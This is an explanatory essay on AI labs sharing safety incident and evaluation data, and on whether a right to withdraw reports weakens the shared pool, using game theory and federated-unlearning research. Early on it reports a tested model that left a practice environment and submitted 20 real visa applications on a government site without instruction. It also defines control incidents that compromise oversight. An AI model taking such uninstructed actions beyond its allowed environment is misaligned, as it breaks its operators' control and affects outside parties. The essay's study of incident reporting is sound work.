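# Does a right to withdraw undermine safety data shared by AI labs and regulators?

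## What AI labs share about safety, and what withdrawing it means

AI safety data records what goes wrong, or nearly goes wrong, when companies build, test and release AI models. Some of it describes incidents, in which an AI system caused or enabled harm or crossed a safety boundary, and near misses, which could easily have become incidents. Much of the rest is evaluation results, which come from tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Since 2025, the companies that develop the most capable models, known as labs, have begun to share some of this data with each other and with governments, mostly by choice. The shared data forms a pool that several labs, and sometimes regulators, contribute to and can use.

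*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that shows what such a record might contain. The AI lab Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

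Suppose a lab puts a report of an episode like this into a shared pool, with its engineers' account of which safeguard failed and when they noticed. Other labs read it. A year later the lab faces a lawsuit and asks to withdraw the report. A right to withdraw may leave the pool with less information, because records disappear from it, or with more, because labs have less to fear from sharing a report they can take back.

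Nobody appears to have published a model or dataset on AI labs that can withdraw the safety data they share. Economists have proved results about individual users who may withdraw their data, and experimenters have measured what people do when they can take back contributions to a common fund. Applying either set of findings to labs requires inference.

### The channels that exist

The labs' own arrangement runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that started in July 2023 with a mandate to build trusted channels for safety information. In March 2025 all of its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories:

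- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, which could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack

Only member firms take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

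In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had used the agreement to share material ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier labs. This is the Forum's own account of its success and contains no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how many reports the members exchanged, or whether six firms contributed about equally or one or two contributed most.

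The Forum also limits what a recipient may do with a report. Its May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, planning for incidents and detecting threats. A member may use a rival's jailbreak report to strengthen its own filters, but the list doesn't allow using it to win the rival's customers.

In that brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, meaning formal notice to an authority, usually under a legal duty. It argues that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting requirements, and it considers voluntary channels better for most near misses. The Forum's members are the companies that would bear those duties, so they have an interest in the argument. It is still plausible, because fear of liability is an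 obvious reason for a company to withhold a report or to want to withdraw one. The Forum noted in slides of the same title, for a workshop two days later, that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

Competition law also causes unease when rivals exchange information. The Forum built its legal arrangements partly to comply with antitrust rules. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to coordinate on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

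In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gave AI labs a clearer channel to the US government. NIST is the national standards institute, the NSA is the signals intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own to pursue a goal. The last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for labs to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The White House declared incident disclosure mandatory the same month, but its statement named no penalty, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*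 (2026).

The agencies use the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. They define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the lab. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

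By these definitions, the visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer observes, because the model left a practice environment for a real one without being told to. A jailbreak does not qualify, because someone is deliberately making the model misbehave, but jailbreaks are among the first things the Forum's members agreed to share. The two channels therefore carry mostly different material, with information about weaknesses, threats and capabilities going to other labs and accounts of agents that overstepped their bounds going to the government.

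The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

There is little public information about withdrawal. The Forum's announcement, progress update and brief set out what members may share and what recipients may do with it. None of the three mentions withdrawal or deletion, so it is unclear whether a member can take back a report and whether the others would then have to destroy their copies. In a press release, the NSA (2026) presented the guidance as help with planning for, recognizing, containing and reporting incidents, and did not mention taking a report back. The terms of exchange with government may still be under discussion. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November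 2, lists incident information sharing among the institute's areas for further work. The planned standards body has not yet started, and its founders have announced no terms for data that members might give it.

### Four acts that go by one name

When a lab announces that it is withdrawing from a pool, it may simply mean exit, in which it contributes nothing further but leaves its old reports in place. Those reports gradually go out of date, as they describe models the lab may no longer offer. A voluntary scheme cannot prevent exit, because nobody can compel a company to keep writing reports it has no duty to write, but it can discourage it. The Forum shares only with its members, so a firm that gave up its membership would presumably lose access to other members' reports.

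Deleting past records is a stronger act. In the strict sense, a right to withdraw is a contributor's right to remove data it has already given. The rules might make a lab choose between leaving all its data in the pool and removing all of it, or they might allow partial withdrawal, in which the lab removes only some. Under partial withdrawal, a lab with thirty reports in the pool could delete the one that embarrasses it and still appear to be a generous contributor.

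A lab may also be willing to leave a record in place as long as nobody uses it for a particular purpose. The Forum's members accept a restriction of this kind from the start, in its list of permitted uses. The restriction a lab is most likely to want later is on using the record as evidence. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as it helps an engineer at another lab. An agreement among companies does not bind a court, so keeping a report out of a courtroom would probably take a statute.

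The mildest request is to remove the lab's name. The lesson and the incident count stay in the pool, but other members can no longer ask the reporting lab a question, or tell whether five similar reports came from five labs or from one lab with a persistent fault. How much anonymity the lab gains depends on how many others could have written the report. In a pool of six firms, a description of the model and the task may identify the author. Removing the name from the pool's copy conceals nothing if the company has already published its own account of the incident, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

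A lab can do one of these acts without the others. It can exit and leave all its records in place, or delete one report and still contribute new ones. If a rule mentions only "withdrawal", the members are left to argue over which of these acts it permits.

### What deletion can still change

Withdrawing a report doesn't take back the protection other labs have gained from it, or anything it revealed about the weaknesses of the lab that shared it. Suppose lab A discovers a jailbreak and shares it in March. Engineers at lab B reproduce the attack, find that it works on their own model, and adjust their filters within a week. When lab A deletes the report the following March, lab B's filters keep working and its engineers still remember how the attack ran. They may also have used the report to generate artificial training examples, which the Forum permits. If lab B has trained its model on those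 examples, it can remove their effect only by retraining the model or finding a way to make it forget them.

But the Forum intends to bring in other frontier labs, and a company that joined after the deletion would find no trace of the attack unless an existing member described it. The same is true of a new employee at lab B who checks the pool to find out why a certain filter exists.

Deleting reports also changes the statistics drawn from them. Hoefer argues for collecting incident reports because one strange event looks like a fluke, while many reports together show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Analysts need the old records to see these patterns. If a pool holds 40 reports and a lab removes ten, a failure that appeared three times may now appear once and look like a fluke again. Anyone who checks last year's published figure against the pool will get a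 different answer, and may be unable to find out why.

Test sets are vulnerable in a similar way. Members might assemble 100 shared jailbreaks into a standard test, and a model might block 90 of them. If one lab then withdraws 20 jailbreaks, 15 of which the model had blocked, the model's score rises from 90 percent to 94 percent (75 of 80) even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from before and after the withdrawal can't be compared unless someone reruns the older models on the shorter test.

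Deleting a report from the pool has a limited effect on its legal use. Deletion removes one place where a litigant or regulator could look, but it does not affect the lab's own files, or the copies other members made unless the rules require them to destroy those copies. NIST, NSA and CISA ask labs to collect, retain and analyze evidence after an incident, so a lab that follows their guidance will still have the underlying record on its own servers.

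How much the other members lose from a withdrawal therefore depends on when the record is useful. A warning about a jailbreak is probably most useful in the first few weeks, before other labs have fixed the flaw. A near-miss report may be of little interest by itself but become valuable three years later, as the ninth example of a pattern. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety data, but if it is right, the same right to withdraw would do far more damage to a pool of near-miss reports than to a pool of warnings, which would lose very little.

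### Sharing a jailbreak report as a game

Whether a lab shares safety data in the first place depends on what it expects the other labs to do. A small example with invented numbers can introduce a few useful concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations.

Three labs belong to a pool. Each has found one jailbreak that also works on the other two labs' models, and each must decide whether to share a report of it. A shared report adds 2 to the payoff of each of the other labs, which can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. It adds nothing to the payoff of the lab that wrote it, which already knows about the flaw. Sharing subtracts 3 from that lab's payoff, because it takes staff time, creates legal exposure and gives information away to competitors. The table shows one lab's total payoff for each combination of its own choice and the other two labs' choices.

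| | Both others share | One other shares | Neither shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| This lab shares | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| This lab withholds | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The reports in the pool are a public good for the Forum's members, who can all use them whether or not they contributed. Firms outside the Forum get nothing. Each report also carries a positive externality, a benefit to other members that the contributor does not count. Here that benefit is 4, or 2 for each of the other two labs. This exceeds the cost of 3, so each shared report makes the labs better off as a group.

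Each lab is nonetheless better off withholding, whatever the others do. In every column of the table, the lower number is 3 more than the upper one because a lab that withholds saves the cost of sharing. If the other two labs share, for example, a lab gets 4 by withholding and 1 by sharing. This is free riding, using the pool while leaving others to supply it. If all three labs reason this way, nobody shares and each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have gotten if all had shared.

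That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable only in this sense and need not be good for anyone. If one lab started sharing while the other two held back, its result would fall from 0 to −3, so none of them starts. Universal sharing is not an equilibrium, because any one lab could raise its own result from 1 to 4 by holding back.

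Members of the Frontier Model Forum do share information, so the example must leave out something that matters to them. They deal with each other year after year, and the others will notice a firm that only takes. The Forum calls information sharing reciprocal and "heavily trust-dependent", which is consistent with each member giving because it expects to receive. A lab may also benefit from its own report, for instance if a rival's engineers reply with a better fix. If that benefit exceeds the cost of 3, the lab will share regardless of what the others do.

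A lab with a right to withdraw decides first whether to share a report and later whether to delete it. Suppose that the cost of 3 consists of 1 for preparing the report and 2 for legal trouble that the lab expects a year later if the report is still in the pool, and that deleting the report would avert the trouble. A lab that gets back 2 from its own report would lose 1 by sharing it permanently, but gains 1 by sharing it and deleting it within the year. The right to withdraw therefore brings this lab's report into the pool for a time. A lab that gets back 4 would have shared its report permanently without the right, for a gain of 1. With the right, it gains 3 by sharing the report and then deleting it, so the pool loses a report that it would otherwise have kept.

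Whether the remaining members gain from a right to withdraw depends on how soon they benefit from the data. If they get the full benefit of a jailbreak report within weeks, they gain the hesitant lab's report and lose nothing when both reports are withdrawn. If the benefit comes from comparing records over many years, they give up a permanent record in exchange for one that is withdrawn before it is of much use.

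## The data-withdrawal game and its equilibria

In the jailbreak example, each lab had one report to share or delete. A lab with many reports must also decide how many to leave in the pool, and its choice may depend on how many the others leave. Ding, Wei and Berry (2023) analyze a game of this kind in *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning*. The players in their game are individual users of a shared AI model. They believe theirs is the first study of strategic withdrawal in which a user may take back only part of its data.

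The game is set in federated learning, where many users train one model together while each keeps its raw data on its own device. When some users withdraw data, those who stay do extra training to remove that data's influence from the model, a process called federated unlearning.

The game starts after the original training, when everyone's data is already in the pool. Each user, or member of the pool, decides how much of its data to keep there, from none to all. All members decide at once, and the analysis treats their costs and benefits as known.

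### What a member gains and pays

Each member's payoff has three parts:

*payoff = ln(total data kept + independence index) − privacy cost − clean-up cost*

The first part measures how well the shared model works for the member. The natural logarithm, ln, gives it diminishing returns. If the independence index is 1, growing the pool from 10 units of data to 20 adds 0.65 to the payoff, and growing it from 20 to 30 adds only 0.39. The total includes everybody's data, so a member that has withdrawn all of its own can free ride, getting the full benefit of what the others leave. A pool that shut out members with no data left would need a different formula.

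The independence index describes how well a member manages without the pool. If everyone withdraws everything, the member is left with ln(index). That number is very negative when the index is near zero, because the member depends on the shared model. A member with a high index loses little when the pool empties. An AI lab with a large testing team of its own would presumably have a high index.

A member's privacy cost is proportional to the amount of data it keeps in. Its unit cost is its concern about privacy multiplied by the uniqueness of its data, meaning how far that data lies from everyone else's.

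A member's clean-up cost is the extra training that other members' withdrawals cause. It grows with the share of data that each of the others withdraws and with the square of that data's uniqueness, so removing data twice as unique takes four times the work. It also grows with the amount of data the member keeps, since the extra training runs on that data, so a member that has withdrawn everything has no clean-up cost. Ding, Wei and Berry leave out the effect of a member's own withdrawal on its clean-up cost. They justify this by the size of applications such as Google's keyboard, which has billions of users, but this reasoning hardly suits a pool of six firms.

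They also assume that a member withdraws data at random, so that what remains is a smaller sample of the same kind. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that we shouldn't expect this of real deletion requests, which depend on who is asking and what the data contains. The game models how much data leaves a pool but does not model which data leaves.

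### Members who make up for one another

Suppose first that clean-up costs nothing. One more unit of data then adds 1/(total + index) to a member's payoff and subtracts its unit cost. The member gains by keeping more until the two are equal, which happens when the total reaches

*target = 1/unit cost − independence index*

This target is the pool size at which the member no longer wants to add anything. Its best response is to keep in the pool its target minus what the others keep there, but never less than zero or more than it has. A member therefore keeps less in the pool when others keep more, which is why economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

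Theorem 2 of the paper states that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if all members start with the same amount of data and no two have the same target. In this equilibrium, the members with the highest targets keep all their data, those with the lowest withdraw all of it, and at most one member in between keeps a part. A member keeps a part if the combined data of all members with higher targets falls short of its own target, but adding all of its data would exceed that target. It then keeps just enough to reach the target. If no member meets this condition, each one keeps or withdraws all its data.

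The proof of the theorem starts from the fact that a member keeps some data in the pool only if the total is no higher than its target. Any member with a higher target than that one still wants a bigger pool, so it keeps all its data in. Two members cannot both withdraw only part of their data, because the total would have to equal each member's target, and the targets differ. Two equilibria cannot have different totals, because no member would want to keep more data in the pool at the higher total than at the lower one.

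An example with invented numbers illustrates the theorem. Members A, B and C have 10 units each and an independence index of 1. Their unit costs are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04, so their targets for the pool's total are 9, 19 and 24. C leaves all 10 units in the pool because the total stays below 24 even with the units B leaves. B leaves 9, which brings the total to 19 with C's 10. A withdraws everything because those 19 units already exceed its target of 9.

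The three members' combined payoff would be higher with a larger pool. Each unit of data benefits all three, so it adds 3/(total + 1) to their combined payoff before costs. The optimal pool includes all of B's and C's data, which have the lowest unit costs, and enough of A's to bring 3/(total + 1) down to A's unit cost of 0.10. The total is then 29, with A keeping 9 units in the pool. The table compares this optimum with the equilibrium, both without restrictions and under a rule that forces each member to keep all its data in the pool or none.

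| | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, partial withdrawal allowed | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| Equilibrium, all or nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.04 | 2.54 | 2.64 |
| Best for the three together | 9 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

In equilibrium, A has the highest payoff of the three, although it leaves no data in the pool. Moving to the joint optimum would lower A's payoff by about half a point and raise B and C's combined payoff by about three quarters of a point. B and C could therefore pay A to keep its data in and still be better off. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) design a scheme of rising price offers for this purpose in *The Price of Ignorance*.

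Substitution also limits the damage when a member leaves for reasons of its own, but only slightly in this example. If C had to withdraw all its data, B would keep 10 units instead of 9. A would still keep none, since B's 10 units exceed A's target of 9. The pool would fall from 19 units to 10, with B replacing one of the 10 units C withdrew.

### Partial withdrawal against all or nothing

A pool could forbid partial withdrawal, so that a member who wants any data back has to take all of it. The rule would shrink the pool if members who would have removed a little removed everything instead, and enlarge it if they removed nothing. Proposition 5 of the paper shows that allowing partial withdrawal can raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that the same is true of members' payoffs.

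In the example, the ban raises the total from 19 to 20. B can no longer withdraw only one unit, so it keeps all 10 in, which gives it a payoff of 2.54, compared with 2.40 if it withdraws everything. A and C each gain about 0.05 from the extra unit, while B loses about 0.001.

If B's unit cost rises from 0.05 to 0.08, its target falls to 11.5. When B can choose freely, it keeps 1.5 units and the pool holds 11.5. Under a ban on partial withdrawal, keeping all 10 units would cost B 0.80 and bring it a benefit of only 0.65, so B withdraws everything. The pool then drops to 10, and all three members are worse off than if B had kept 1.5 units.

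Corollary 2 gives the general conditions for both outcomes when clean-up is free. The ban's effect depends on the one member that would otherwise have kept only part of its data in. If that member responds by keeping everything in, it loses and the others gain. If it withdraws everything, everyone loses. If no member would have kept only part in, the ban changes nothing.

In the example, the break-even point is a unit cost of about 0.065. At that cost, B would keep about 4.5 of its 10 units in the pool if it were free to withdraw. Under a ban on withdrawal, B contributes all 10 units if it would otherwise have kept more than about 4.5 in the pool, and none if it would have kept less. Anyone writing a pool's rules would need to know which kind of member is more common, and that can't be learned from the game.

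Ding, Wei and Berry compare the harm from an extra option with Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers each have a 65-minute journey until a shortcut opens that takes no time to drive. Taking the shortcut is best for each driver whatever the others do, but they all end up on the two roads that slow down in heavy traffic, and the journey takes 80 minutes. Partial withdrawal is a similar shortcut. Extra options can't hurt someone deciding alone, but in a game each member is also affected by the options the others take.

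The likeness is limited because the new road leaves every driver worse off, including those who use it, while in the three-member example only A and C lose. B gains from being able to withdraw a single unit, though only by a thousandth of a point, so the example is closer to ordinary free riding on a small scale.

### How withdrawals spread

A clean-up cost gives members a reason to withdraw data when others do. When one member withdraws data, the pool shrinks, which makes each remaining unit more valuable and encourages the others to keep theirs. But the withdrawal also creates work for the remaining members in proportion to the data they keep, which encourages them to withdraw too. If the second effect is stronger, members keep more data when others keep more, and economists call their choices strategic complements.

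Ding, Wei and Berry use the term "positive externality" for this, but they mean how one member's choice responds to another's. In the usual sense, members of this pool enjoy a positive externality whether or not clean-up costs anything. In the example of A, B and C, each member's data benefits the other two, yet Ding, Wei and Berry would call the externality negative because the members keep less when others keep more.

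Let a member's full unit cost be its privacy cost per unit plus the clean-up cost per unit that others' withdrawals have already caused. Under the best-response formula, a member follows another in withdrawing data if one more unit withdrawn by the other would raise the first member's full unit cost by more than the square of its current value. Corollary 1 in the paper gives a different inequality, which does not appear to follow from the formula, but under both, following is most likely when the withdrawn data is unusual and clean-up is expensive.

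Consider an example with three identical members with 10 units each, a uniqueness of 1, a privacy cost of 0.02 per unit, a clean-up cost of 0.05 and an independence index of 12. If all three keep everything, the last unit each member keeps is worth 1/42 (about 0.024), and its only cost is the privacy cost of 0.02 because there is nothing to clean up. No member wants to withdraw, so this is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 3.54 for each member.

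Now suppose all three members have withdrawn everything. A member that kept a first unit would gain 1/12, or about 0.083, but it would lose 0.02 in privacy and 0.05 in cleaning up after each of the other two, a total of 0.12. No member wants to keep anything, so this is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of only 2.48. All three prefer the full pool, but none can restore it alone.

One member's withdrawal can move the group from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose a member withdraws everything because of a lawsuit. The full unit cost of the other two rises from 0.02 to 0.07. Each would then do best to withdraw all of its data even if the other stayed, because a first unit would add only 1/22, or about 0.045. Once both have left, the first member has no reason to return when the lawsuit ends.

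Smaller disturbances can have the same result if the members adjust in rounds, each responding to what the others kept in the round before. If all three start by keeping 9.5 of their 10 units, they next keep 9, then about 3.3, and then nothing. If they start at 9.6, they go back to 10. A third equilibrium lies between these starting points, at about 9.54 units each, but any small change upsets it. The game has no rounds, so this only illustrates how the best responses interact. In a two-user example in the paper, the users take turns responding and cycle through the same four points without settling into collapse or recovery.

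Both equilibria exist in this example if the independence index is between about 8.3 and 20. Below that range, a member depends on the pool enough to keep some data in it even if everyone else has withdrawn, so the pool can't collapse completely. Above 20, members would trim their contributions even in a full pool. According to Proposition 2, "all keep" and "all withdraw" can coexist when members have very different data, high clean-up costs, small amounts of data and modest concerns about privacy. A small pool of labs could meet these conditions, except for the modest privacy concerns, but the clean-up cost would have to come from somewhere else. A lab might have to retrain a filter built on other labs' reports, or rerun old tests after a test set has shrunk. If members may keep what they have learned from a deleted report, the clean-up cost is close to zero and the game is again one of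 substitutes.

### What the simulations found

Ding, Wei and Berry also computed equilibria for ten users, assigning each user's data a random level of uniqueness. Without clean-up costs, the four users with the least unusual data withdrew nothing and the other six withdrew everything, as Theorem 2 predicts. With clean-up costs, users with more unusual data still tended to withdraw more, but the ranking was less consistent.

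They then made one user's data 50 times more unusual. Before this, user 9 kept all its data in the pool, users 8 and 10 kept part of theirs, and the other seven kept none. Afterwards, user 9 kept only part of its data and users 8 and 10 withdrew completely, leaving user 9 as the only contributor. A fiftyfold change is extreme, and the authors report results for one representative set of random values, so the simulation shows that withdrawals can spread in this game, but not how often they would.

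In a further comparison of the ten users, allowing partial withdrawal raised or lowered their combined payoff and the amount of data left in the pool, depending on how unusual the data was overall. The theory predicts such mixed effects. In one case, nine users preferred to have the option and one preferred a ban.

*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier game that makes the spread of withdrawals easier to see. Users can only stay or leave altogether, and are assumed to care about payments and costs but not about how well the model works. Their decisions then affect one another only through the clean-up cost, so each departure can only push others toward leaving. Ding, Sun and colleagues find an equilibrium by starting with everyone in the pool, removing those who would be better off outside, recalculating the clean-up cost for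 the rest, and repeating until nobody else wants to leave. This game, too, can have more than one equilibrium.

In *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a different way one withdrawal can lead to another, in which deleting some users' data makes the model worse for users with similar data. They warn that users harmed in this way have less reason to stay, "potentially triggering a cascade of withdrawals". Such a setting need not have more than one equilibrium. They prove that, when a server pays users to stay, the equilibrium among users with differing data is unique.

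*FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this second route with 64 users, 48 with one kind of data and 16 with another. It had five of the 16 withdraw, and each remaining user then left if its loss of accuracy and its clean-up burden together outweighed the value of the model. Two of the methods for removing the five users' data adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, and these worsened the results for similar users and led more users to leave. No one else left under the three methods that retrain the affected parts or the whole model.

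These departures came from a formula rather than from people's decisions, so they don't show how often real users or labs would follow one another in withdrawing. They do suggest that the method of deletion matters as much as the right to demand it. Withdrawals might harm a pool less if it can delete a record without damaging the remaining ones.

### When a right to withdraw changes nothing

In the example of A, B and C, the pool shrinks from 30 units to 19. This does not establish that the right to withdraw caused the loss, because the game begins with all the data already in the pool and does not explain why members contributed it. A member that foresaw its own withdrawal might never have contributed its data.

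To see what the right itself changes, let each member first contribute some data and then keep all or part of that contribution in the pool. Suppose that:

- costs and benefits arise only from data that stays
- contributing and withdrawing are free, for the member and for everyone else
- each member knows everything relevant from the start and settles both steps in a single decision, without seeing what the others do

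If a member contributes 10 units and withdraws 6, every member then gets exactly what it would have gotten had that member contributed 4 and left them there. Members can therefore reach the same outcomes with or without a right to withdraw, so both games have the same equilibria. A would contribute nothing if its contribution were permanent and would withdraw everything if it were not. The pool ends up with 19 units either way. This result does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the payoffs when clean-up is free.

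The jailbreak example fails the first condition, because a report had already benefited the labs by the time its author deleted it.

Clean-up costs violate the second condition. In the example of three identical members, if contributions were permanent, the only equilibrium would be for all 30 units to stay in the pool, because nobody could withdraw and there would be nothing to clean up. A right to withdraw adds a second equilibrium, in which everyone leaves.

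The third condition fails if members learn something after they contribute. Ding, Wei and Berry say users withdraw partly because they often discover how useful the model is, and how much their data reveals about them, only by taking part. Their game starts after that discovery. Suppose a member must either keep all 10 of its units shared or withdraw them all, and keeping them shared would bring a benefit of 0.65. The loss from sharing is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.2. The average loss of 0.7 exceeds the benefit, so the member would refuse to contribute permanently. With a right to withdraw, it contributes, learns the loss, and stays if the loss is low. But if the high loss were 1.0 instead of 1.2, the average would be 0.6 and the member would have contributed permanently. A right to withdraw would then lead it to leave whenever the loss was high, which is half the time.

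The game of Ding, Sun and colleagues includes this kind of learning. Users accept a payment for a certain amount of data, discover during training how unusual their data is, and only then decide whether to leave. Those who leave must return the payment, since otherwise everyone could collect it and go. Ding, Sun and colleagues compare this arrangement with a ban on withdrawal. When clean-up is expensive and a ban would not worry users much, users do better with the right to withdraw and the company running the system does better with the ban. When clean-up is cheap and a ban would make users far more anxious about privacy, users do better with the ban and the company does better with the right. Users thus prefer the arrangement that costs them more, because the company cannot see each user's costs and has to overpay most of them, and it overpays by more when costs are high. That result would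 not apply to a pool that pays nobody.

The third condition also fails if members can see what others have contributed before deciding what to withdraw. In the example with A, B and C, if C contributes only 9 units, B, which wants a total of 19, has to keep all 10 of its own in the pool. The pool still holds 19 units, but C has shifted one unit of the burden onto B. If all three had made permanent contributions without seeing each other's, C would have had no reason to hold back, because B could not have responded. Cianfarani and Cohen call requesters adaptive when they react to the effects of earlier deletions. In one of their examples, a woman sees no need to delete her data from a model until the model, changed by other people's deletions, begins to reproduce her personal information.

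Finally, members may have contributed their data under different terms. They may have had a legal duty to share it, accepted payment for it, or believed they could never take it back. If the rules then change to allow withdrawal, the data in the pool no longer reflects what members would choose to leave there. This is the case where the game of Ding, Wei and Berry applies as written, because the 30 units are already in the pool and a new right to withdraw reduces them to 19.

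## How a lab's reasons to withdraw differ from a person's

Ding and colleagues designed the withdrawal game with ordinary people in mind, such as users of Google's keyboard. These users don't compete with one another, they withdraw data mainly to protect their privacy, and they have a legal right to do so. An AI lab faces the same basic choice of how much data to leave in a common pool, but it differs in what it stands to lose by sharing, its relations with the other members, and its legal position.

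### Six members instead of millions

In a large pool, one member's withdrawal barely changes each member's benefit. Suppose 1,000 members have contributed 10 records each and have an independence index of 1. If one withdraws everything, each member's benefit falls by ln(10,001) − ln(9,991), or 0.001. In a pool of six such members, it falls by ln(61) − ln(51), or about 0.18. A lab in a pool of six would therefore notice the effect of its own withdrawal.

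The figure of 0.18 probably overstates the loss, because in the game a member stops benefiting from data it withdraws. A lab that withdraws a report still has its own copy and what it learned from it. It loses only the benefits of combining its records with those of others, such as a shared test set or a count of how often a failure recurs.

A threat to withdraw also has more force in a small pool. The combined loss to the other members is similar in both pools, about 1.0 in the large one and 0.9 in the small one. But in the large pool that loss is spread across 999 members, and none of them would bother to negotiate over 0.001. In the small pool, five labs lose 0.18 each, and they are few enough to meet and offer the sixth something to stay, such as a narrower list of permitted uses.

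The lab that would lose least by leaving the pool has the most bargaining power. If a lab has an independence index of 100 because it runs a large testing team, it loses only about 0.06 in benefits by withdrawing, while the others still lose 0.18 each. In a pool of six, a dependent lab therefore has a reason to stay, and an independent lab has a way to win concessions.

A lab also can't ignore the clean-up work that its own withdrawal causes, which Ding and colleagues left out of each user's payoff. Including this work makes partial withdrawal less attractive, because a member that withdraws half has to help clean up after itself. A member that keeps everything causes no clean-up, and one that withdraws everything does none. In the earlier example of three identical members with 10 units each, including the work would lower a member's payoff by 0.125 if it kept 5 units, but would change nothing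 if it kept 10 or none. Labs would then lean toward keeping or withdrawing everything, even if the rules allowed partial withdrawal.

### Costs that jump

A user in the game loses only privacy by leaving data in the pool, and that loss grows steadily with the amount of data. Han and colleagues also count only privacy, but in their formula each additional record takes away more of it than the last. A lab has more reasons to withdraw, because its report could expose it to legal liability, damage its reputation, reveal trade secrets or help its rivals.

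Only future harms can justify a withdrawal. Deletion cannot make rivals forget what they have read, so the risks of exposing trade secrets and helping rivals are mainly reasons not to share, or to stop sharing. Labs are more likely to delete reports to avoid liability or damage to their reputations, because a report can remain in a pool for years before anyone outside obtains it.

Fear of helping rivals can lead a company to stop sharing information. In a 2003 dispute described in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005), Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center for internet security to which it had been reporting software vulnerabilities. The company claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors. If so, asking CERT to delete the reports would have achieved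 little, because others already had the information.

A lawsuit can suddenly raise a report's expected cost to a lab. If a near-miss report would cost the lab 20 if it came up in court, and the chance of this is 2 percent, the expected cost is 0.4. When somebody sues the lab over a similar failure, the chance may rise to 50 percent and the expected cost to 10, although the report hasn't changed.

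A share offering could have a similar effect. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks in a prospectus, and investors may sue if the description was misleading. A candid report that contradicts the prospectus becomes dangerous to the company, and lawyers and journalists have new reasons to look for it.

In the game, such a jump can turn the most generous member into one that gives nothing. In the earlier example, member C leaves all 10 of its units in the pool because its unit cost is only 0.04. If that cost triples to 0.12, C's target for the pool's total falls from 24 to about 7. Member B alone keeps more than that in the pool, so C withdraws everything.

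The law may forbid a lab from deleting reports when it most wants to. US courts can penalize a party that destroys relevant evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. A lab that knows this might routinely delete old reports before anyone complains, and the pool would lose records that would never have caused trouble.

Costs can also fall again. *HermesHFL* (2026), a design for adapting language models to data that stays with its owners, allows for participants who withdraw when their privacy concerns grow and rejoin when those concerns fade or a legal restriction expires. A lab might similarly want to withdraw its reports from the pool during a lawsuit and be willing to restore them afterwards. The game leaves this out, since its members choose once and their costs never change.

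### When the other members are rivals

No user in the game is worse off because another user has a better model, but labs worry that a competitor's better model will hurt them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs as private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share, and warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom unless they coordinate on safety research.

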